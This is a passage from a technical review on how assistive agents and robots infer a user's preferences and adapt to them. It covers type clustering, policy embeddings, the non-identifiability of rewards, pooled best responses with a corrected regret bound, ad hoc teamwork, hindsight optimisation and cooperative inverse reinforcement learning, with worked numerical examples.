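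### Types learned from recorded people

With inverse reinforcement learning, a developer must decide in advance which features users might care about, and the agent must search a large space of weights for each new person. *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan et al., 2015) shortens the search by first sorting demonstrators into a few types. An industrial robot held a box while a person refinished one side, and had to shift and tilt the box into a comfortable position for that person. Fifteen people recorded their own actions and the moves they wanted from the robot.

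The sorting algorithm describes each type by a table of how likely each action is to follow another. It starts with random tables, assigns each recording to the table that makes it most probable, and recalculates each table from its assigned recordings. It repeats the last two steps until no recording changes group. The researchers chose four groups because a fifth would not have made them much tighter. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group, and the robot planned its moves using a belief about which of the four types the user was.

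Thirty-six other people worked with the robot in three ways: they gave it spoken commands, it inferred their type using rewards that an expert had written by hand, or it inferred their type using the learned types and rewards. The researchers analysed data from 30 of them, excluding two who left part of a questionnaire blank and four more to keep the groups equal. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they commanded it (p < 0.01), which is expected because a robot that waits for commands cannot anticipate actions. They also found the robot with the learned types more responsive than the one with the expert's rewards (p = 0.01), but not significantly more responsive than the one they commanded (p = 0.20).

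The task took 102.8 seconds on average with the learned types, 107.4 with commands and 111.4 with the expert's rewards, but these differences were not statistically significant. Times varied much less with the learned types than with commands (a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 33). The researchers then compared times at each of the four places where people had to stand. The learned types saved time at two of them, where people struggled to work out which commands would bring the box into position. At the far left, where a few simple moves were enough, people finished sooner by giving commands. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they came after the main result. Several participants also said they preferred to be in control.

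The study is better evidence that a robot can recognise a familiar situation than that it can discover an unknown user's preferences. The experimenters told people where to stand, and that position largely determined how they needed the box. The study also had no comparison robot that ignored the person, so it does not measure how much the inference helped.

An earlier study collected data closer to personal taste. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) recorded 18 people in a task where the person places three screws and the robot drills them. The group an expert labelled "safe" wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, while the "efficient" group wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. The algorithm's sorting agreed with the expert's 96.5% of the time. But each person had swapped roles with the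 robot and drilled the screws themselves three times, which showed directly what they wanted it to do. Someone who only places screws in the usual order may not reveal which group they belong to.

With only four types to choose from, a robot may need just a few actions to identify a user's type, whereas the sequential method on the grid has to find one point in a square. The drawback is that the robot treats everyone as one of the four types, including people who fit none of them.

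*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) does not use a list of types. It trains a neural network to turn a recorded episode of an agent's behaviour into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises how the agent acts. During training, a second network has to imitate the agent in one episode using the embedding from a different episode, and embeddings of the same agent have to lie closer together than embeddings of different agents. This training requires no rewards.

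In the cooperative test, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and sent a short binary message to a listener, which then moved. The speakers and listeners were all artificial, and the listeners had learned to read messages from different speakers. A speaker that received embeddings of the listeners averaged −17.20 with listeners it had not trained with, while one that received no embeddings averaged −18.99 (closer to zero is better). Both scored about −11.7 with familiar listeners, so the embeddings recovered roughly a quarter of the score lost with unfamiliar ones. Embeddings of unfamiliar listeners were also much harder to tell apart than those of familiar ones.

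Every listener wanted to reach the same landmark as the speaker, so the listeners differed only in their habits. An embedding can record that a user always walks past the apples without recording whether the user likes them. An agent that uses embeddings to serve users with different goals must learn during training, while it still sees rewards, which response suits each pattern of behaviour.

### When different wishes produce the same behaviour

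The user's choices on the ten fruit trips are consistent with more than one set of values. The algorithm settled on +0.42 for apples and −0.42 for pears, but +1.42 and +0.58, or −0.58 and −1.42, predict the same choices, because only the gap between the two values affects which fruit the user takes. The algorithm arrived at its answer because it started from zero. A user with the second pair of values likes both fruits, so a helper should fill their basket. A user with the third pair dislikes both and took fruit only because every trip required choosing one, so a helper should leave their basket empty. If users had been free to take nothing, a helper could have told these cases apart by how often they did so.

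The equations for the noisily rational user show how general this is. Take any behaviour π that gives every action some chance, choose any numbers V(s) at all, one for each state, and define the reward as

r(s, b) = log π(b | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, b) V(s′)

A noisily rational user with this reward behaves exactly according to π. Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. Ghosh and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity by assuming that only two cells on the grid carry any reward for the user.

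Gleave and Toyer point out that some differences between rewards, including a change of scale, never alter which policy is optimal, so they can be ignored. This helps an agent that will face the same choices as the person it watched, but a helper usually faces different ones. Adding 1 to the value of both fruits made no difference to a user who had to take one of them, but it changed the best choice for a helper that was also free to take neither.

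Armstrong and Mindermann make the more radical objection that all of these methods assume the user is at least roughly rational, which behaviour cannot confirm. They split a person into a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions, and show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Someone who walks to the apples every morning may love apples and plan well, may hate apples and plan so badly that they always do what they like least, or may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same walk tomorrow, so watching for longer cannot distinguish them.

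Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of the behaviour also fails to identify what the user wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest value adds almost nothing to that length, so "loves apples and plans well" and "hates apples and plans perversely" are about equally simple. The account that treats the behaviour as a fixed routine is among the simplest of all, since it contains little more than the behaviour itself. An account that people would find reasonable has to describe human biases in detail and is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples and leave it as a conjecture, but the argument about reversed signs does not depend on it.

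Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring what people want from their behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but it is too crude to account for biases.

An agent that saw rewards in training has another way to learn how behaviour relates to wants, because it could check during training whether people who walk to the apples are pleased to get them. The objection applies to an agent that has only ever seen behaviour. The agent trained with rewards still has to make a narrower assumption, that a new user turns wishes into actions in much the same way as the training users did. This may be wrong for a particular person, and their behaviour alone will not always reveal the error.

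Users whom the agent cannot tell apart often need the same help. A person who values both fruits at −0.5 and one who values both at −1 will avoid them in nearly the same way, and the best helper for either one leaves the fruit alone. Ghosh and colleagues' largest errors in estimating θ usually arose when different values of θ led to equivalent behaviour. Their adaptive helpers still did better in these cases than the ones that never adjusted.

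The reply fails when the agent can do something that the user cannot. Suppose a jar stands on a shelf that the user is too short to reach. The user never reaches for it, whether or not they want it, so an agent that began with a 50% belief that they want the jar is still at 50% a year later. But the best response is to hand the jar to a user who wants it and leave it on the shelf otherwise. Gleave and Toyer describe this problem more generally. Two rewards can agree everywhere the user went but have different best actions in places the user never visited.

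This failure matters because people often want an assistant for the things they can't do themselves. A change in circumstances can provide the missing evidence. If somebody leaves a stool in the kitchen, the user's next few actions may show whether they wanted the jar. The agent could also ask the user to choose between having the jar and leaving it. Gleave and Toyer note that this would avoid the ambiguity but demand more of the user's attention.

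## Can prepared responses to known user types serve a new user?

An agent that has estimated its user's type must still decide how to act. Developers can work out most of this before deployment, while rewards are available, by preparing responses to many possible users. After deployment, the agent observes its new user and picks the prepared response that seems to fit. This can work well if the new user resembles one the developers prepared for, or at least needs the same help. The evidence for this comes from experiments, because the main theoretical guarantee allows losses far larger than the total reward available.

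### A pool of policies or one network

Ghosh and colleagues built two agents of this kind, AdaptPool and AdaptDQN. To train AdaptPool, they choose a set of user types that covers Θ, such as the points of a regular grid. For each type θ they construct the decision process M(θ), solve it for the best response, and store that policy together with θ. After deployment, AdaptPool repeats one cycle at every step:

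1. It observes the current state.
2. It estimates the user's type from the user's actions so far.
3. It finds the stored type nearest to the estimate.
4. It takes an action from the policy stored with that type.
5. It adds the user's latest action to its record.

If the pool holds fruit values at steps of 0.25, an estimate of (0.8, 0.45) selects the policy for (0.75, 0.5). The helper keeps this policy until the estimate moves closer to another stored type, so small shifts in the estimate usually don't change what it does.

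AdaptDQN replaces the pool with one neural network, a *deep Q-network*, which estimates the long-term value of each action from the state and the user's type. Each round of training draws a type at random from a grid with steps of 0.25, computes the best response to that type, and calculates the value of every action in every state under that policy. It then adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to those values. Training lasted about 50 million iterations. After deployment, the network receives the estimated type in place of the true one, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

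The network is much more compact than the tables it learns from. With 81 types, 625 states and 5 actions, the tables hold 253,125 action values, while a network of the size Ghosh and colleagues used has 6,085 weights. The network can also respond to an estimate that lies between the training types without rounding it to the nearest one, but its outputs there are interpolations, and no theorem bounds their error. Training it still requires solving decision processes, because every type drawn in training needs its own best response.

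### The guarantee for a slightly wrong type

Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that plays the best response to the wrong type. If the user's true type is θ and the agent plays the best response to θ̂, their theorem states that

Regret_θ(π*_θ̂) ≤ εα·r_max/(1 − γ) + I·√(2βε)·r_max/(1 − γ)²

The term on the left of the sum covers mistakes about what the user likes, and the term on the right covers mistakes about what the user will do. The symbols have these meanings:

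- ε is the largest possible distance between θ and θ̂. For AdaptPool it is the error of the estimate plus the distance from the estimate to the nearest stored type.
- r_max is the largest reward for one step. Rewards lie between 0 and r_max.
- α limits how fast rewards change with the type. If two types are a distance d apart, the reward for any action in any state differs by at most α·r_max·d.
- β limits how fast the user's behaviour changes with the type. For types a distance d apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is at most βd in every state.
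- I is the user's *influence*, which measures how much the user's choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It is 0 if the choice makes no difference and 1 if two choices can lead to entirely different states. (The formula in the paper reaches 2 in that case, but half of it is enough for the proof.)

The proof, which appears in the longer 2019 version, compares one policy in two worlds, M(θ) and M(θ̂), that have the same states and actions but differ slightly in their rewards and in how the user moves. The rewards differ by at most εα·r_max at each step, which sums to at most εα·r_max/(1 − γ) over time with discounting.

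The bound on the difference in movement starts from the divergence between the two users' action probabilities, which is at most βε. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between those probabilities add up to at most √(2βε). Multiplying this by I bounds the difference in the probabilities of the next state. If some of that probability goes to the wrong state, the policy can lose all later reward, which is at most r_max/(1 − γ). This can happen at every step, so summing the losses introduces a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

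### A missing factor of two

The proof's last step has a gap. The argument so far compares one policy in two worlds, but regret compares two policies in one world. Connecting the two takes an extra line:

J_θ(π*_θ) − J_θ(π*_θ̂) = [J_θ(π*_θ) − J_θ̂(π*_θ)] + [J_θ̂(π*_θ) − J_θ̂(π*_θ̂)] + [J_θ̂(π*_θ̂) − J_θ(π*_θ̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π*_θ̂ is the best policy for θ̂. Each of the other brackets compares one policy in two worlds, so the regret can be as large as twice the limit for a single comparison, although Ghosh and colleagues count that limit only once.

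A small example contradicts the theorem as stated. There is one state, the user's behaviour has no effect, and r_max is 1. Action A earns 0.6 − θ and action B earns 0.4 + θ, so α is 1. The true type is θ = 0, so A is worth 0.6 and B 0.4. An agent that estimates the type as 0.11 values A at 0.49 and B at 0.51, so it always picks B. It loses 0.2 at every step, a discounted total of 20 at γ = 0.99. The theorem's bound is only 0.11/(1 − 0.99) = 11.

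The repair is easy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the same two-part comparison and conclude that the regret is at most twice the one-policy error. They also give the standard form of the one-policy result, in which the movement term is half as large as the one Ghosh and colleagues use. Doubling that standard form restores the movement term to its original size, so only the reward term has to change:

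Regret_θ(π*_θ̂) ≤ 2εα·r_max/(1 − γ) + I·√(2βε)·r_max/(1 − γ)²

In the example, this version allows a loss of 22, and the actual loss is 20.

### What the guarantee amounts to in numbers

The missing factor matters little in practice because the movement term is so much larger. If α, β, I and r_max are 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.25, no policy can earn more than 100. The original reward term is 25 and the movement term is about 7,071, so the theorem limits the loss to about 7,100. With the correction, the limit is about 7,120. Both limits are so far above 100 that even an agent that took the worst action at every step would satisfy them.

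The movement term alone falls below 100 only if ε is less than 0.00005. The requirement is somewhat looser for a less patient agent. At γ = 0.9, the most it can earn is 10, and the movement term falls below that if ε is less than 0.005. This is still a demanding standard for an estimate based on watching someone walk around.

Lobel and Parr trace much of the excess to the way the standard argument adds up errors. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, without noticing that the shares soon add up to more than the whole. They track instead how much the two worlds' predictions still overlap, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step but never drops below zero. With r_max = 1, a reward error of at most ε_R and a movement error of at most ε_T, the one-policy error is at most

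1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No smaller limit is possible, because there is a pair of worlds that reaches this one exactly. In the example with ε = 0.25, the limit is about 98, and doubling it gives a limit on regret of 196. This is far lower than 7,100 but still uninformative when an agent can lose at most 100. The doubled limit becomes informative once ε is below about 0.0002.

Because of the square root, halving ε reduces the movement term by only 29%. The square root comes from assuming that the divergence between two users' behaviour grows in proportion to the distance between their types. For noisily rational users of similar types, the divergence scales with the square of the distance, which would remove the square root. If all the constants were still 1, the term would then fall below 100 at an ε of about 0.007.

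The guarantee is tighter for users who cannot affect what happens next. With I = 0, the movement term disappears, and at ε = 0.25 the corrected limit is 50 out of 100. The limit is so loose for other users because it has to cover tasks like the gold game, where a single mismatch ends the game. On the fruit grid, bumping into the user only deducts 5 points, and the game continues.

The theorem also leaves out regret from the learning period. It applies to an agent that plays one stored policy from the beginning, but AdaptPool may have played several bad ones before its estimate improved. In the gold game, an agent that guesses wrong knows the user's type exactly one step later. Its ε is then zero, so its new policy has zero regret under the theorem, even though the game is already over. Ghosh and colleagues set out to minimise the largest regret over the whole run, including learning, but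 the theorem doesn't bound this.

### The fruit grid experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested AdaptDQN and two versions of AdaptPool on the five-by-five grid with 441 simulated users, whose fruit values covered every combination from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1. For each user they averaged 10 runs, measured over 1,000 episodes of 500 steps. Every possible user type was within a distance of 1 of a stored type in the coarse pool, and within 0.25 in the fine pool.

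Three other helpers ignored the user's behaviour. One picked a type at random and played the best response to it. The other two were the fruit-avoiding stationary policies mentioned earlier, one chosen by average regret and the other by largest regret.

The largest regret was much smaller for AdaptPool and AdaptDQN than for any of these three, and the fine pool did better than the coarse one. Ghosh and colleagues plot the results as curves, on scales that run to 80 for the largest regret and 20 for the average. Their maps of total reward use a scale from 0 to 45, which gives some idea of how much reward was available.

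The rules of the game suggest that the gain came from the 100 of 441 test users who like both fruits. A user who likes apples and dislikes pears spends most of the time at the apples, and a helper who joined them there would lose 5 points for the collision and gain at most 1 for the fruit. The best response to such a user, or to one who dislikes both fruits, is to stay away from both. Only when the user likes both does the helper have something to collect, which is whichever fruit the user is not standing on. The two stationary policies therefore probably served most of the other users well and gave nothing to these 100.

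The comparison may also slightly overstate the adaptive agents' advantage. Both stationary policies were best responses to a particular type, one to (0.1, −1) and the other to (0, −0.1). A policy that picks fruit only some of the time, like the one with the smallest worst-case regret in the earlier apple example, might have performed closer to the adaptive agents.

The adaptive agents also did well with users whose types they had estimated badly, since the wrong type often predicted nearly the same walks as the right one. For an error of 0.8, the top of the scale on the error map after 1,000 episodes, the theorem would allow a loss of more than 12,000. The theorem's bound depends on the distance between the estimated and true types, but a wrong estimate lowers the helper's reward only if it calls for different actions. On this grid it rarely does, since the helper mainly needs to know whether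 the user likes both fruits and which one they prefer.

These are favourable conditions. The simulated user ignored the helper and chose actions by the same noisily rational rule that the inference method assumes, so the method started with the right model of its user. The runs were also very long. Half a million steps would take about 139 hours at one move per second, and the curves don't show how a helper would do with a user who stayed for an afternoon.

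### How many responses a developer must prepare

A pool with steps of 0.25 needs nine values for each fruit, from −1 to +1, so two fruits require 9 × 9 = 81 policies and ten require 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Even if a computer could solve each decision process in a millisecond, it would need 40 days to fill the pool for ten fruits. The maximum distance from a user to the nearest stored type also grows, from 0.18 with two fruits to 0.40 with ten.

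Filling the pool densely enough for the theorem to be useful is infeasible. With all the constants at 1 and γ at 0.99, bringing the movement term below 100 for two fruits would take about 800 million policies, even with a perfect estimate of the user's type.

There can be far fewer different responses than types. For many of the 81 types on the grid, the helper's best response is to avoid fruit, and a developer could store that policy once. But the developer first has to find out which types share a best response, and with ten fruits that could again mean solving an enormous number of decision processes. AdaptDQN could avoid this by training on a sample of types and generalising to the rest, but Ghosh and colleagues tested it only with two fruits.

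A stored policy may also fall short of the best response to its own type. A computer can find the best response exactly on a grid with 625 states, but in larger tasks developers have to train a policy, which may not come close. For *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, developers trained a policy for each test partner and then tried every policy with every partner. They found that a policy trained from scratch against a single partner often does worse than an agent could do with that partner. An agent that always plays the policy stored for the nearest type could therefore miss a better one in its pool. Developers can catch some of these cases by testing all the combinations before deployment, while they still have rewards.

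### Recognising a football team

Developers can also prepare an agent for partners that already exist, instead of covering every point in a space of types. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) does this in simulated football. Its agent, PLASTIC-Policy, joined a team of attackers that had 50 seconds to score against a defence. Its teammates came from seven existing programs, none of which had been written to work with unfamiliar teammates. Six of the programs had competed in the 2013 RoboCup, an international robot football competition.

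The agent practised with each team for 100,000 episodes. It used rewards for goals to learn a policy for playing with that team, and recordings of the practice to learn a model of how the team moved. The model predicted the team's next positions by finding the most similar recorded situation and looking up what happened next.

In the test, the agent joined one of the seven teams without knowing which. Without needing a reward, it compared the players' movements with the predictions of all seven models after each action, updated its belief about which team it had joined, and followed the policy for the most likely team.

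PLASTIC-Policy updates its belief more cautiously than Bayes' rule would. If a team's model gave the observed movement a probability of P, the agent multiplies that team's weight by 1 − 0.1 × (1 − P), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. One failed prediction reduces a team's weight by at most 10% before rescaling, whereas Bayes' rule could rule the team out permanently.

This caution slows learning. In the earlier example, Bayes' rule reached odds of about 19 to 1 after three steps toward the apple, while the slower rule needs about 56 steps to get there. In return, a habit distorts its estimates less. After the apple lover's ten habitual pears, it would put the odds on "pear lover" at 1.6 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under Bayes' rule. It would still reach the wrong answer if the habit lasted long enough.

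Barrett and Stone compared PLASTIC-Policy with two other agents. One learned a single policy from all seven teams' data. The other tried out the seven policies and tracked which led to goals, using a *bandit algorithm*, a method for choosing among options by their past rewards. The researchers ran 1,000 trials with two attackers against two defenders, and another set with four attackers against five. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues later added much longer runs of the bandit in *Making Friends on the Fly*.

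| | Two attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts scored without the agent | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| One policy for all teams | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| Bandit after 100 episodes | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| Bandit after a very long run | 41.8% (10,000 episodes) | 35.7% (20,000 episodes) |

PLASTIC-Policy soon scored about as often as an agent that was told which team it had joined. With two attackers, it did significantly better than the single policy and the bandit in each of the first 25 episodes. With four attackers, it did better than the bandit throughout and better than the single policy after the third episode. After five episodes, it ranked the correct team first 90% of the time, but it needed more than 15 episodes to assign that team a probability of 90%.

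The bandit learned from whether each attempt led to a goal, but it needed thousands of episodes to outperform the single policy. A goal comes at most once per episode and depends heavily on luck, whereas players' movements provide evidence after every action. Behaviour can therefore guide an agent faster than reward can when the agent only has to choose among responses it learned earlier, which is encouraging for agents that receive no reward.

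However, the benefit of recognising the team was modest. With two attackers, the team scored between 34% and 44% of the time across all the ways of choosing the agent's policy, including at random. With four attackers, the range was 30% to 38%. Most of the agent's contribution with two attackers came from being another competent player on the field.

The agent had also practised with all seven teams that it met in the test, so only the identity of its current team was unknown, although Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues call the teams "previously unknown". The experiment therefore shows that an agent can quickly recognise a team it has practised with, and is weaker evidence that it can adapt to a new one. All the attackers wanted to score, so the agent never had to learn what its partners valued.

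*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) addresses teams that differ significantly from those in the library. It adds transfer learning, in which a new policy starts from the parameters of an old one, and reports that the combination helped in the same football task. Training a new policy with reinforcement learning normally requires rewards, so this method is of limited use to an agent that receives none after deployment.

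### Choosing a partner for real players

In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues tried prepared responses with people. In their computer game, Team Space Fortress, two players fly spaceships around a shielded fortress. One player, the bait, enters the danger zone and draws fire. The shield opens while the fortress shoots, which gives the other player, the shooter, a chance to destroy the fortress. The team's score is the number of times it destroys the fortress in a one-minute game.

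The researchers prepared 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies by several methods, including reinforcement learning, hand-written rules and imitation of recorded players. They had every bait play with every shooter and stored the average scores in a table. When a person plays as shooter, the agent checks how probable the person's recent actions would be under each of the 11 shooter policies. It selects the most similar policy, looks up which bait scored best with that shooter, and plays that bait in the next game. The agent needs no score from the new player because it uses the scores stored before deployment.

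In the first experiment, people played with agents that never changed their policy. Li and colleagues recruited 104 people online and obtained usable data from 25 shooters and 29 baits. Teams scored higher when the person played more like the policy listed in the table as the agent's best partner. The correlation was 0.83 for human shooters and 0.64 for human baits, or about 70% and 40% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that scores between artificial players carry over to people. Part of the correlation may reflect skill, since a good player is likely to resemble a good policy whoever the partner is.

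Li and colleagues tested the adaptive agent in their second experiment. They recruited 134 people and assigned each to one of three partners for 15 games. The adaptive agent chose a new policy before each game based on the previous game. The random agent drew a new policy for every game, and the fixed agent drew one policy at the start and kept it. After exclusions, 42 human shooters and 29 human baits remained. The analysis left out the first five games as practice.

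With human shooters, the adaptive agent's teams scored 42.3% higher than the random agent's (p = 0.008). They did not score significantly higher than the fixed agent's teams over all ten games (p = 0.122), although they outscored both other groups in games 6 to 8 (p < 0.01). With human baits, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.52). The adaptive agent classified most human baits as the same type, so it played the same shooter policy about 90% of the time and hardly adapted. Li and colleagues suggest that people may have played the bait in very similar ways, or that the library may have lacked policies resembling theirs.

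Neither comparison agent was the best single policy for everyone, which would have been harder to beat. We can estimate how much harder from the published scores for seven of the baits and seven of the shooters. The table gives the average number of times per minute that artificial teams of these baits and shooters destroyed the fortress.

| How the agent's policy is chosen | Agent plays bait | Agent plays shooter |
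|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Best single policy for all partners | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Best policy for each partner | 6.0 | 6.7 |

In the bait role, an agent with perfect knowledge of its partner does only about 3% better than one that always plays a single good policy. Much of the 42.3% advantage over the random agent may therefore have come from avoiding bad policies, which an agent could do without observing its partner. In the shooter role, the agent had more to gain from knowing its partner, about 10%, but in that role it could not tell people apart. These figures come from artificial players, and people might have differed more.

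The benefit of identifying a partner also varies between tasks in larger comparisons. *JaxAHT* compared methods for ad hoc teamwork in a foraging game, the cooking game *Overcooked* and the card game Hanabi. No method was consistently best, and methods that give the policy a learned summary of the partner helped mainly where partners took on distinct roles.

People also adapted to the agents in Team Space Fortress. Those who kept the same fixed partner improved with practice, and from the ninth game onward they had largely caught up with people who had an adaptive partner. The prepared responses therefore saved people a few minutes of practice, which would matter most to someone who works with an unfamiliar agent only briefly.

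## How should an agent act while it is still unsure of the user's goal?

AdaptPool and PLASTIC-Policy both pick one type of partner and play the response prepared for it, even when the evidence barely favours that type. This can earn less reward than asking the user first. Suppose a helper has to bring its user either apples or pears. The right fruit earns 10 points, the wrong fruit loses 10, and asking loses 1 because it interrupts the user. If the helper thinks the user wants apples with probability p, bringing apples earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. At p = 0.6, that is only 2 points, while asking first earns 10 − 1 = 9, provided the user answers truthfully. Asking is better until p reaches 0.95, where both options earn 9.

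If the user's answer is right only 90% of the time, asking is worth 7, and the helper should stop asking once its belief reaches 85%.

The helper may also have an action that suits both kinds of user fairly well. Suppose bringing one of each fruit earns 6 whatever the user wants. A helper that cannot ask should then bring both until it is 80% sure of the user's type. A helper that knew the type would never ask or bring both, so a pool of best responses to individual types contains neither action, however many types it covers.

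### The goal as a hidden state

A POMDP weighs guessing, hedging and asking in a single calculation. Here the hidden part of its state is the user's goal, and the value of a belief b about that goal is

V(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b_o) ]

R(b, a) is the reward of action a, averaged over the possible goals. The sum covers every observation o the agent might make next, each of which has probability P(o | b, a) and leads to a revised belief b_o. The formula omits the visible part of the state for brevity. In the fruit example, asking has an immediate reward of −1 and leads to certainty, which is worth 10, so with γ = 1 the total is 9. Information is valuable here only because it improves later actions, with no separate bonus for curiosity.

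*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a person and a robot who cook together. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, each of them adds one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and they receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal the person wants. If the person chooses ingredients without considering the robot's past or future actions, the person is part of the robot's environment and the problem is a POMDP. Its solution is a *conditional plan*, such as "add meat now, then add bread if the person adds bread, or tomatoes if the person adds tomatoes".

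The number of conditional plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. On the fruit grid, where the helper and the user each have five moves, a three-step plan must specify one first action, five second actions (one for each move the user might make) and 25 third actions. Those 31 choices, with five options each, give about 5 × 10²¹ possible plans. Algorithms can discard most of these without examining them, but no known method solves every case efficiently. In 2010 Fern and Tadepalli proved that choosing optimally is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. But a simple greedy rule has bounded regret in the same setting, which is some reason to look for good approximations.

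### Acting as if the doubt were about to vanish

One such approximation is *hindsight optimisation*, also known as QMDP. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied it to a robot arm that helps a person who is steering it with joysticks. The method assumes that the agent will learn the user's goal for certain at the next step. The value of an action a in situation x is then a simple average:

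Q(b, x, a) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

Q_g(x, a) is the total reward for taking action a now and acting perfectly from then on, if the goal is g. Computing it requires only an ordinary decision process for each goal, with nothing hidden. (Javdani and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign.)

The average favours actions that help with several goals. If the robot's hand is midway between two objects and each is equally likely to be the goal, moving toward one means moving away from the other, so the robot stays put. If both objects lie ahead, the robot moves forward, since that brings the hand closer to both.

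Hindsight optimisation never acts to gather information. Suppose the fruit helper can also wait at no cost. Hindsight optimisation values bringing apples at 2, asking at −1 + 10 = 9, and waiting at 0 + 10 = 10, because it assumes that the helper will learn the answer without asking. The helper therefore waits. If the user is also waiting, nothing changes, and the helper keeps waiting at every later step.

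Javdani and colleagues consider it acceptable for a robot arm not to seek information, because the user's constant joystick movements already provide evidence. To seek information, the arm would have to move the user's hand to wherever the possible goals call for the most different movements, which people would probably find annoying. The robot also updates its belief using only the joystick input, not the movements it adds itself. Otherwise it could move toward the cup, treat this movement as evidence that the user wanted the cup, and grow more confident without any new evidence from the user.

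### Tests with a robot arm

Javdani and colleagues compared their method, hindsight optimisation, with *predict-then-act*, in which the robot gives little or no help until it can predict a single goal with confidence. In the first study, ten people with robotics experience used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control. On average they preferred predict-then-act, rating their preference 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), though with so few people this was not statistically significant.

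*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studied a harder task, eating. Twenty-three able-bodied people had to line up a fork, held by a robot arm, with one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: no help, predict-then-act, hindsight optimisation, and a fully automatic arm that chose the bite itself.

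The bites were close together, so the predict-then-act robot had no confident prediction 69% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach one. By then the user had already turned the fork to point downward, which was the hardest part of the task and the same for all three bites. The robot with hindsight optimisation did this part immediately. People were faster with it than with predict-then-act or no help (p < 0.001 for both), speared their chosen bite more often, and ranked it above predict-then-act (p = 0.006). Predict-then-act was not significantly faster than no help.

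The fully automatic arm was the fastest, but one participant complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimisation, the robot also resisted the user if the camera had misjudged a bite's position, and kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it. The robot inferred which bite the user wanted but treated the bites' positions as known, so it could not learn from the corrections that the camera was wrong.

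In a third study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the person and robot could not work on the same box at once. When the robot used hindsight optimisation, it spent less time colliding with people and they spent less time idle than when it predicted the person's box and then committed to its own choice. Total completion times were mixed, because the committed robot could use a better motion planner once it had decided.

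### A game with one shared reward

In all these methods the user behaves as if the robot were not there. *Assistance games* drop this assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined them under the name in their title. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), where a^H is the user's action and a^R the agent's;
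- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which only the user knows the true one, θ;
- a single reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), that counts for both players;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

The agent's policy depends on the history of states and actions, which contains no rewards. Here θ specifies only what the user wants. The user's behavior is part of the solution, a pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the user, that together earn the most reward on average.

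Because the reward is shared, the user gains from teaching the agent. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The user first makes two items of any kind, then the agent makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A user with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if working alone. An agent that takes this choice at face value infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, for a combined reward of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the user makes one of each instead, the agent infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a combined reward of 51. The user gives up 0.02 on their own items but gains about 4 in total. Making one of each gives a higher combined reward for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

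The same incentive appeared in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, where robots had lower regret after a demonstration designed to teach than after one that collected the most reward.

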